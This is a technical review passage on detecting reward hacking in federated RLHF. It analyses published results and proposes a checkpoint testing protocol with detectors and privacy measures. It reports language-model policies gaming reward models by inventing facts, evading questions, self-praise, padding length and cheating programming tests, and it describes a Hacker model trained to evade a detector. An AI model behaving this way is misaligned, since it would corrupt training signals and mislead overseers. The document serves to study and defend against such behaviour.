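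A smaller conflict appears in the ranking task. When the policy was trained on Kendall's score under the average, min or adaptive rule, that score rose from 0.38 to at least 0.50, but the average Borda score fell from 0.50 to between 0.46 and 0.48. The two measures can disagree about a single answer. If the group's order is A, B, C, D, the ranking B, A, C, D has a Kendall score of 0.67 and a Borda score of 0.30, while A, D, C, B has a Kendall score of 0 and a Borda score of 0.60. A policy can therefore improve on one measure by giving up accuracy on the other, so somebody has to decide which better represents what the group wants.

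### Results that are hard to interpret

The 2025 paper defines its Wasserstein and KL "rewards" as distances, so 0 is a perfect match and higher values are worse. PPO maximises its reward, so a policy trained on these formulas as printed would learn to move away from the groups' opinions. But training on the Wasserstein measure cut the average distance from 0.10 to 0.05 or less, so the code must have reversed the sign. The paper does not specify whether this happened before or after the server combined the groups' values.

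The max and min select different groups depending on whether they are taken over distances or reversed scores. The lowest distance belongs to the best-served group, but the lowest reversed score belongs to the worst-served group, so a row labelled "min" could describe a policy trained for either. The adaptive rule has the same problem because it gives more weight to groups with low past values. If those values are distances, the groups it favours were already well served.

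The results are only weak evidence about which reading is right. With the Wasserstein reward, the max gave the lowest average distance, 0.03, and the highest worst-group distance, 0.07, compared with 0.05 and 0.06 for the other rules. This pattern fits a max that follows the best-served group, but the differences are only 0.01 or 0.02 and come from single runs. *APPA* removes the ambiguity by subtracting the Wasserstein distance from 1, so that higher is always better, and by replacing the KL measure with a Jensen–Shannon score.

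The paper's discussion also overstates the adaptive rule's results for the worst-off group. It gives worst-group Borda scores of 0.61 for training on the Borda reward and 0.53 for training on exact matches. The results table lists these as average scores, with worst-group scores of 0.45 and 0.42. Plain averaging has higher worst-group scores in both cases, 0.47 and 0.44.

### Invalid answers

Srewa and colleagues report in *APPA* that the policy often gave invalid answers until they added a reward for correct formatting. Some answers had the wrong number of values or extra text, and some had shares that did not add up to one. The final reward is

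0.85 · group score + 0.15 · format score

and an answer that the system cannot read at all scores zero.

Invalid answers are a warning sign because reward formulas sometimes fail to penalise them. Cosine similarity, for example, ignores the numbers' overall size, so shares of 0.90, 0.30 and 0.30 score the same as 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, although the first set adds up to 1.5. But invalid answers count as reward hacking only if they scored at least as high as valid ones. *APPA* does not report their scores, and PPO can also damage a model's formatting when doing so does not increase the reward.

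Including a format score in the reward does not guarantee that the policy will follow the format. When Qwen was trained on countries' shares with the adaptive rule, its format score fell from 0.933 to 0.896 while its average group score rose from 0.730 to 0.824. At the weights above, the drop in format score lowered its reward by less than 0.006, while the rise in group score added 0.080. The other models mostly kept their formatting, and in the ranking task nearly every trained policy had a format score of 1.

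### FedBis and FedBiscuit

*On the Client Preference of LLM Fine-tuning in Federated Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses an outside judge to look for reward hacking. In its FedBis method, each participant trains a binary selector, a language model that reads two responses and picks the better one. The server averages these selectors into one. It then generates pairs of responses, uses the averaged selector to pick the better response in each pair, and trains the policy on the results with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no numerical reward.

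FedBiscuit trains several selectors. Periodically, each participant tests all of them on its own data and joins the cluster of the selector that best predicts its choices. The server then moves participants between clusters until the clusters are equal in size, so that no selector is trained on only a few people's data. When the server compares two responses, it chooses the one that most selectors prefer. One faulty selector cannot determine the result by itself, but a cluster can be outvoted even when it objects strongly.

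To test the selectors, Wu and colleagues had a fixed model write several summaries of each Reddit post and let each selector choose one. Auto-J, a separately trained judge model, rated the chosen summaries. The researchers repeated this as the selectors trained for 500 rounds. With FedBis, and with a selector trained centrally, the ratings rose and then began to fall, a decline Wu and colleagues call reward hacking. With FedBiscuit, the ratings had not begun to fall by round 500.

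This checks the selector against an outside judge. Here the selector changes and the amount of optimisation stays the same, whereas in the experiments by Gao and colleagues the reward model stayed fixed while the policy optimised it harder. The decline could come from ordinary overfitting, and it does not show that a policy learned to exploit the selector.

FedBiscuit may have avoided a decline within the 500 rounds partly because its selectors train more slowly. In the summary task, FedBis and FedBiscuit both use updates from five participants per round, but FedBiscuit divides them among three selectors, so after 500 rounds each has had about a third as many updates as the single FedBis selector. A longer run would show whether FedBiscuit prevents the decline or only delays it.

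FedBiscuit's majority vote was barely more accurate than FedBis, agreeing with human choices 70.52 per cent of the time compared with 70.44 per cent. If three selectors were each as accurate as FedBis and made independent errors, their majority vote would be right 79 per cent of the time. Either the selectors shared most of their errors or each was less accurate than FedBis, perhaps because it had learned from fewer people. Noise in the human choices would also limit the gain.

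Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) state in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, a later version of the work, that FedBiscuit overcomes reward hacking, but the comparison of trained policies is less favourable. The table shows how often each policy's summaries beat reference summaries. The first row uses a different policy from the other two, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

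| Selector model | FedBis | FedBiscuit, three selectors | FedBiscuit, five selectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 71.35% | 80.65% | – |
| Qwen-2-0.5B | 86.69% | 78.45% | 73.97% |
| Qwen-2-1.5B | 82.45% | 80.18% | 76.22% |

FedBiscuit did better than FedBis with the LLaMA selectors, but with both Qwen models, adding selectors made the results worse than FedBis's single selector. The Qwen results use more than 6,500 comparisons per policy, so the random choice of test posts cannot explain gaps this large. If FedBiscuit had removed a serious reward-hacking problem, it should have beaten FedBis more consistently.

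These win rates also cannot show whether the policy was over-optimised. For the LLaMA row, Wu and colleagues report each method's best result within the 500 rounds, which hides any later decline. To detect over-optimisation, they would need to track both the selectors' approval of the policy's responses and an outside judge's ratings during DPO. Wang and colleagues note in their survey of reward hacking that DPO can also over-optimise a policy, so avoiding a numerical reward does not remove the risk.

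### Other federated work in 2026

As of October 2026, no published federated study appears to have tracked both the training reward and an independent check while a policy trained. Recent federated work has mostly compared finished policies or improved other parts of the process.

The federated experiment closest to this topic is *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images. Each participant has its own reward model, and a learned router decides which one should score a given response. Policies trained on averaged rewards won about as many comparisons as the policy trained with the router, and sometimes slightly more, but they scored lower on faithfulness, which measures whether an answer sticks to what is in the image. On detailed descriptions, a policy trained on only one participant's reward model scored 5.73 for faithfulness,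 while the router's policy stayed above 8.1.

A policy that wins comparisons while inventing details would be typical reward hacking, so the faithfulness gap is another warning sign. But a comparison of finished policies cannot show whether faithfulness fell as the training reward rose or was low from the start. *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* also reports that fixed ways of combining the reward models gave unstable accuracy across participants. The instability could come from exploitable errors, or from averaging that loses what each model had learned about its own kind of question.

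In other methods the participants train the policy themselves. *FedMOA* (2026) has each participant train on several rewards and send the server its model parameters and reward weights, but not the rewards. *Fed-GRPO* (2026) uses statistics about the participants' rewards to guide how the server merges their models, on the grounds that the merged model can learn more from a participant whose rewards vary widely. A faulty reward model can also produce widely varying rewards, so an independent check would be especially useful here. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) concerns an earlier stage, in which participants train shared reward models and then adapt them to their own data.

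An outside judge would not always show whether a policy is reward hacking. *Federated Agent Optimization* (2026), a survey of federated methods for AI agents, cites research showing that language models used as judges have systematic biases, and that no single judge is reliable across tests of web-browsing agents. For instance, if Auto-J and a participant's selector both favour longer summaries, a policy could do well with both by writing longer ones.

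In centralised experiments, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026, *Rent-Seeking Language Models*) trained policies from three model families against proxy reward models and tracked their quality with two gold reward models. The gold models showed that between 41 and 66 per cent of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in quality. The proxies were equally accurate but encouraged different faults. One rewarded confident detail, and in at least 97 per cent of tests, policies trained on it made up facts about things that do not exist. The other rewarded a show of diligence, and policies trained on it avoided answering between 67 and 98 per cent of factual questions. Groups with equally accurate reward models could likewise teach a policy different bad habits. The survey experiments could not have revealed either habit, because their policies answer only with numbers or letters.

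## How to test a federated run for reward hacking

To test for reward hacking in a federated run, each group has to compare its training reward with what its members think of the model's output, and repeat the comparison as training goes on. The groups have to do this themselves because the server holds no human answers. Gao and colleagues made the same comparison using a gold reward model in place of people. Researchers have tried most of the steps below only in centralised training.

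| Step | Who carries it out | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve human answers, state the target, set a stopping rule | Groups and server | Ordinary experimental practice |
| Compare training reward with an independent check as the policy trains | Each group | Centralised training only |
| Watch score profiles, response length and samples | Mostly the server | Centralised training only |
| Run a trained detector | Each group | Centralised training only |
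| Release protected statistics about each group | Groups | Theory and a simulated federated system, but not RLHF |

### Before training

Each group sets aside human answers that never contribute to the training reward. In the survey task, these are answers to questions that the group keeps out of both PluralLLM's training data and the examples it gives PluralLLM. The group can then score the policy's estimates against the real shares, using the same formula as the training reward, and reuse the same answers throughout the run.

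Testing free-text responses takes more work because people cannot rate them until the policy has written them. The group can reserve prompts and ask members to rate new responses at each checkpoint, or use a judge model trained on separate data. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, that judge models add their own uncertainty unless they are anchored to human or task-based checks.

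An outside check can miss reward hacking, as an experiment with a deliberately biased judge shows. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment called CHERRL. It adds a bonus for a known bad habit to a language-model judge's score, and records the score with and without the bonus. One policy learned to praise its own answers. Its score on a test of instruction following fell from 31.7 before training to 23.7, but its score on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, rose from 10.3 to 10.5. The researchers suspect that the comparing model favoured the same habits. A group that relies on a judge should therefore check it against human ratings late in the run as well as at the start.

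The parties also write down the target and a stopping rule before they see any results. They might agree to raise average approval as long as no group ends up worse off than it started, and to stop if any group's check falls significantly below its starting value. The rule should also specify which checkpoints to test. In six CHERRL runs, reward hacking began between step 68 and step 478, so a few widely spaced checkpoints could miss the start by hundreds of steps.

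### At each checkpoint

1. The server saves the policy, generates responses to the reserved questions and measures the KL divergence from the starting model.
2. Each group scores the responses twice, once with its reward model and once against its human answers.
3. The group returns the two averages and their standard errors, and keeps the individual answers.
4. The server plots both averages against KL divergence, with a separate chart for each group.

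It also helps to plot them against the training step, because some changes in a policy, such as adopting a flattering tone, can involve very little KL. Wang and colleagues point this out in their survey of reward hacking.

In this invented run, a model is trained on the average of three groups' scores. Each cell gives the training reward, then the result of the independent check.

| | KL 0 | KL 2 | KL 5 | KL 10 |
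|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.73 / 0.70 | 0.78 / 0.73 |
| Group 2 | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.64 / 0.63 | 0.70 / 0.67 | 0.75 / 0.70 |
| Group 3 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.54 / 0.52 | 0.58 / 0.48 | 0.62 / 0.44 |
| Average | 0.560 / 0.560 | 0.617 / 0.603 | 0.670 / 0.617 | 0.717 / 0.623 |

Group 3's check ends 0.06 below where it started, although the score from its own reward model rises by 0.12. The combined reward and the average check both rise throughout, so anyone who looked only at the bottom row would miss this decline and conclude that training was working, if a little less well than they would expect from the reward.

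The last checkpoint is still the best if the target is average approval, and by that standard the policy has not hacked the combined reward. If the target is the approval of the worst-off group, the best checkpoint is the one at KL 2, and training beyond it is over-optimisation. Group 3's reward model has become misleading under either target.

The separate rewards help to identify the cause. Suppose group 3's training reward had fallen to 0.43 instead of rising to 0.62. The combined reward would still have risen, from 0.560 to 0.653, but the problem would be the averaging rule, because group 3's reward model would have reflected the group's loss correctly.

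### How many answers the check needs

A fall of 0.06 means little if chance could easily produce it. Let s be the standard deviation of the check scores and d the smallest fall worth detecting. With separate questions at each checkpoint, the number of scored responses needed per group per checkpoint is

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · s² / d²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall. If s is 0.25 and d is 0.05, n is about 390. With that many responses, the standard error of the difference between two checkpoints is 0.018. Group 3's final fall of 0.06 is more than three times that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. At KL 5 the check was only 0.02 below its starting value, which could easily have been noise.

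Using the same questions at every checkpoint reduces n, because a question that is hard at one checkpoint is usually hard at the next. If the scores at two checkpoints have correlation ρ, n becomes 390 · (1 − ρ), or about 195 questions at ρ = 0.5 and 80 at ρ = 0.8. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula for this paired comparison that also allows for several responses to each question. Averaging those responses removes some of the randomness in the policy's output. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), an evaluation that uses both pairing and averaging can detect differences several times smaller.

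Pairing responses matters most for small groups. With 100 responses per checkpoint, the smallest fall a group could reliably detect is about 0.10 if the responses are unpaired and 0.044 if they are paired with ρ = 0.8.

Repeated testing produces false alarms. Testing three groups at three later checkpoints means making nine comparisons with the start. If nothing had changed and the tests were independent, at least one would show a significant fall about 20 per cent of the time. Dividing the 5 per cent significance level by nine would prevent most of these false alarms, but the test would then need about 650 responses instead of 390. It takes less work to reserve a second set of answers and use it only to confirm an alarm.

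Answers to ten versions of a question about immigration tend to be related, so they provide less evidence than answers to ten independent questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples each question together with all its paraphrases when it estimates the error. It also cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60 per cent too small. To reach the precision those standard errors imply, a group would need roughly three to six times as many answers.

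The same paper uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. A group could score two samples from the starting policy before training begins. If the scores differ significantly, the group has underestimated the noise. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark papers in which only 16 per cent took the simpler precaution of using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

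### Cheaper warning signs

Human answers are expensive, so it makes sense to watch for signs that can be measured at every training step, such as the share of rollouts with a suspicious pattern of scores. In the maths experiment by Yuan and colleagues, responses that scored 0 for correctness but 1 for both format and length quickly dominated the rollouts. With three groups, the server could count the rollouts that score above 0.8 with two groups and below 0.3 with the third.

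This count can show that the policy is neglecting a group, but not that a reward model is faulty. In the three-group example, group 3's profile would have kept looking better because its scores were rising.

Response length is even easier to record, and a sharp change in either direction is worth investigating. Average length collapsed in the run by Yuan and colleagues. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that it rose from 142 to 341 tokens when an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on a reward that favoured long answers. Length is of little use in the survey task, where every answer is one short line. The share of invalid answers, or a second scoring formula applied to the same estimates, would be more useful there.

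The server can also examine the policy's activations without asking the groups for anything. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes a measure called energy loss, which tracks the size of the activations in the policy's final layer. In the work it reviews, these activations shrank sharply as reward hacking set in, apparently because the policy was ignoring the prompt and reverting to a rewarded template.

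To stress-test a reward model, a group first changes only a response's formatting, then damages only its meaning. If the score changes more in the first case than in the second, a policy can probably exploit the reward model. For a survey predictor, the group could reword a question or reverse the order of the answer options, neither of which should change the predicted shares much.

Somebody should also read samples from early and late in the run. Five of the CHERRL researchers each read the same 120 responses without knowing which stage of training each came from, and rated a particular bad habit as absent, emerging or dominant. All five agreed on 85 responses, and on all but one of the other 35 their ratings differed by only one step. But they knew which habit to look for, which a group reading its own policy's responses would not. In a federated run, members of each group should do the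 reading, because an outsider may not notice what offends them.

A language model can do some of this reading. CHERRL describes an agent that compares early and late responses, forms a hypothesis about the shortcut and searches the training log for the point where the model began exploiting it. The agent saw the prompts, responses, scores and grading criteria, but not the score without the bonus. It found the hacking in all six runs. Its estimated starting point was within 16 steps of the reference point in five runs and 82 steps late in the sixth. Two simpler monitors, which judged a fixed selection of responses without comparing checkpoints, each missed the hacking in three runs. Because all six runs contained hacking, the test doesn't measure how often the agent would flag a run without it.

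The reference points depended on two conditions. Training had to raise the average bonus above a threshold, and the habit had to appear in at least a set share of the highest-scoring responses. The researchers tried twelve combinations of thresholds and used the most common result. In one run, their results differed by 142 steps because the habit developed gradually. A stopping rule that uses such signals should therefore specify a range of thresholds in advance. Otherwise, a small change in one threshold could determine the outcome.

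### Trained detectors

Some researchers train a separate model to recognise reward hacking. In Adversarial Reward Auditing, a method by Beigi and colleagues, a language model called the Hacker learns to get high scores from a frozen reward model. A small network called the Auditor learns to recognise the Hacker's responses from the activations in the reward model's second-to-last layer. The Hacker also gets a higher reward for escaping detection, so the two improve together.

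The activations contain information that the score leaves out. Beigi and colleagues collected 500 genuine and 500 exploitative responses, all with scores above 0.85. The reward model's average score was 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploitative ones. The Auditor put the probability of being genuine at 0.89 for the genuine responses and 0.21 for the exploitative ones.

For flattery, excessive length and cheating on programming tests, the Auditor reportedly flagged 4.4 to 6.8 per cent of genuine responses by mistake and missed 5.2 to 8.6 per cent of exploitative ones. Another part of the paper gives an average AUC of 0.82. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random exploitative response as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. These results cannot come from the same test, because error rates that low would require an AUC of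 at least 0.85 for each kind of exploitation. The AUC of 0.82 is the safer guide to the Auditor's performance on unfamiliar data.

Even at the better error rates, a detector raises many false alarms when hacking is rare. If 20 of 1,000 responses are exploitative, a detector with the error rates for flattery would catch about 18 of them and wrongly flag about 67 others. The trend in the flagged share is more informative than any single flag, because the share would rise from about 7 per cent with no exploitation to about 15 per cent if a tenth of the responses were exploitative.

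Detectors also do worse on kinds of exploitation they were not trained on. An Auditor trained on either flattery or length detected the other with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77, but transfer to or from programming gave only 0.55 to 0.62. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark built from eleven public datasets, found similar limits. Off-the-shelf language models had AUCs between 0.817 and 0.962 on its main set of open-ended tasks, but the four strongest were less accurate on the two sources that involve long sequences of tool use. Extra training improved average performance, but the gains did not transfer to other kinds of task.

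Without labelled examples, it is hard to know when a detector is right. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) used labels from three experts on 2,156 training episodes. For another 13,091 episodes without such labels, it counted an episode as hacked if at least three of six detectors flagged it. In 18.3 per cent of these unlabelled episodes, only one or two detectors flagged hacking. The paper treats many of these cases as subtle or emerging hacking, but some could equally be false alarms.

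Other detectors look for unusual responses instead of learning from examples of cheating. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model called InfoRM to discard information that does not help it predict preferences. They then measure how far each response's internal representation z lies from those of the starting model's responses:

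distance² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the starting model's representations. If those representations follow a normal distribution, a standard statistical test gives the probability of a distance at least this large. The method flags a response when that probability is below 0.01, so it should flag about 1 per cent of ordinary responses. In training runs on four language models, the flagged share stayed low at first and then rose abruptly. Miao and colleagues suggest using this share to decide when to stop training.

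The test needs a particular kind of reward model. Miao and colleagues found that outliers did not reliably indicate hacking in an ordinary reward model, so a group could not simply apply the test to PluralLLM. In their study, GPT-4, rather than people, labelled the hacked responses, using a list of known faults such as excessive caution and repetition. A response can also be an outlier because it is better than anything the starting model wrote.

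Each group would have to run either kind of detector on its own reward model, because the server receives only scores. Building an Auditor requires examples of responses that the group actually likes, which a small group may lack. An Auditor trained on one group's preferences might misclassify a response that suits another group as exploitation.

Beigi and colleagues use the Auditor to reduce the reward for suspicious responses. This may protect well, but Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that a policy trained against a detector can learn to evade it. Parties that use the Auditor this way therefore need another check that doesn't affect the reward. The drift test described earlier can't serve as this check, because the parties use it to choose a reward before the main run and it doesn't monitor the policy.

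### What secure aggregation hides

Some federated systems use secure aggregation, in which participants mask their numbers so that the server learns only the total. *FairFed* (2021) describes this as typical when participants send model updates. If it were applied to group scores, it would hide the individual scores that the test needs. In the three-group example, the sum of the checks rises from 1.68 to 1.87, and the server could not tell from those totals that group 3's check score had fallen. It also could not count suspicious score profiles.

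The simplest solution is for each group to run its own test and raise an alarm if its check falls. The groups can do this under secure aggregation by sending 1 for an alarm and 0 otherwise. From the total, the server learns how many groups are worse off, but not which ones. If the groups also send the squares of their average checks, the server can calculate the spread between groups, which in the example grows from 0.04 to 0.13. A wider spread could mean that some groups were harmed, or only that some gained more than others.

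Alternatively, a group can add a little random noise to its average before publishing it. Suppose 390 members each contribute one score between 0 and 1. Under differential privacy, a parameter ε limits how much any one person's data can change the probability of a published result, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 1, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.004, far too little to hide a fall of 0.05 in the average. *Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning* (2023), a survey, describes both approaches in other federated systems, where participants calculate unfairness locally or add noise to what they send.

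Protecting members' privacy takes many more people if members do not trust anyone to calculate the group's average. *You Can't Fix What You Can't Measure* (Juarez and Korolova, 2022) studies systems in which each person's device adds noise to both their group and the model's score before sending them. Its scores run from −1 to 1, so an error of 0.1 equals 0.05 on the scale used here. One of its methods needs 100,000 people at ε = 1.86, or a million at ε = 0.63, to keep the error in the gap between two groups below 0.1 with 99 per cent probability. Cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many people at the same ε. The error also grows rapidly for groups that make up less than 1 per cent of participants, which are often the groups most in need of the test.

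Each checkpoint weakens this protection. By the simplest accounting, four releases at ε = 0.63 add up to about ε = 2.5, so the parties have to balance test frequency, precision and privacy.

Local testing also relies on honest reports, because a group that wants more influence could falsely claim that its score on the check has fallen. Juarez and Korolova suggest that a regulator or public-interest auditor could take the measurements, and such a body could also hold the reserved answers.

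### What to do with the results

| Result | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and check rise for every group | Real improvement | Continue |
| Reward rises for every group, but the checks fall | Errors that the reward models share, or too much optimisation | Stop and return to the best earlier checkpoint |
| One group's reward rises while its check falls | The policy is exploiting that group's reward model | Pause and retrain that model |
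| One group's reward and check both fall while the others rise | The combination rule is trading that group's approval for the others' | Change the rule if the target forbids the trade |
| Rewards barely move | Too little optimisation to reveal much | Draw no conclusion about hacking |

A growing gap between reward and check is not enough reason to stop. In the example, Group 1's reward ended 0.05 above its check, but its members were better off than at any earlier checkpoint. In a case like this, the parties could continue training and test more often. If a check falls by less than the test can reliably detect, they should collect more answers before deciding whether to stop.

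Mistaking a faulty reward model for an unsuitable rule for combining rewards could make reward hacking worse. In the example, group 3 had the lowest score at every checkpoint, so switching from the average to the worst-group objective would have trained the policy entirely on group 3's reward model, which the policy was already exploiting.

Retraining works best with new human ratings of the policy's recent responses, because those are the responses the reward model gets wrong. The group should not use its reserved answers for this, or they will no longer provide an independent check. Training should resume from a checkpoint before the fall, because correcting the reward may not restore abilities the policy has lost, as in the maths experiments by Li and colleagues.
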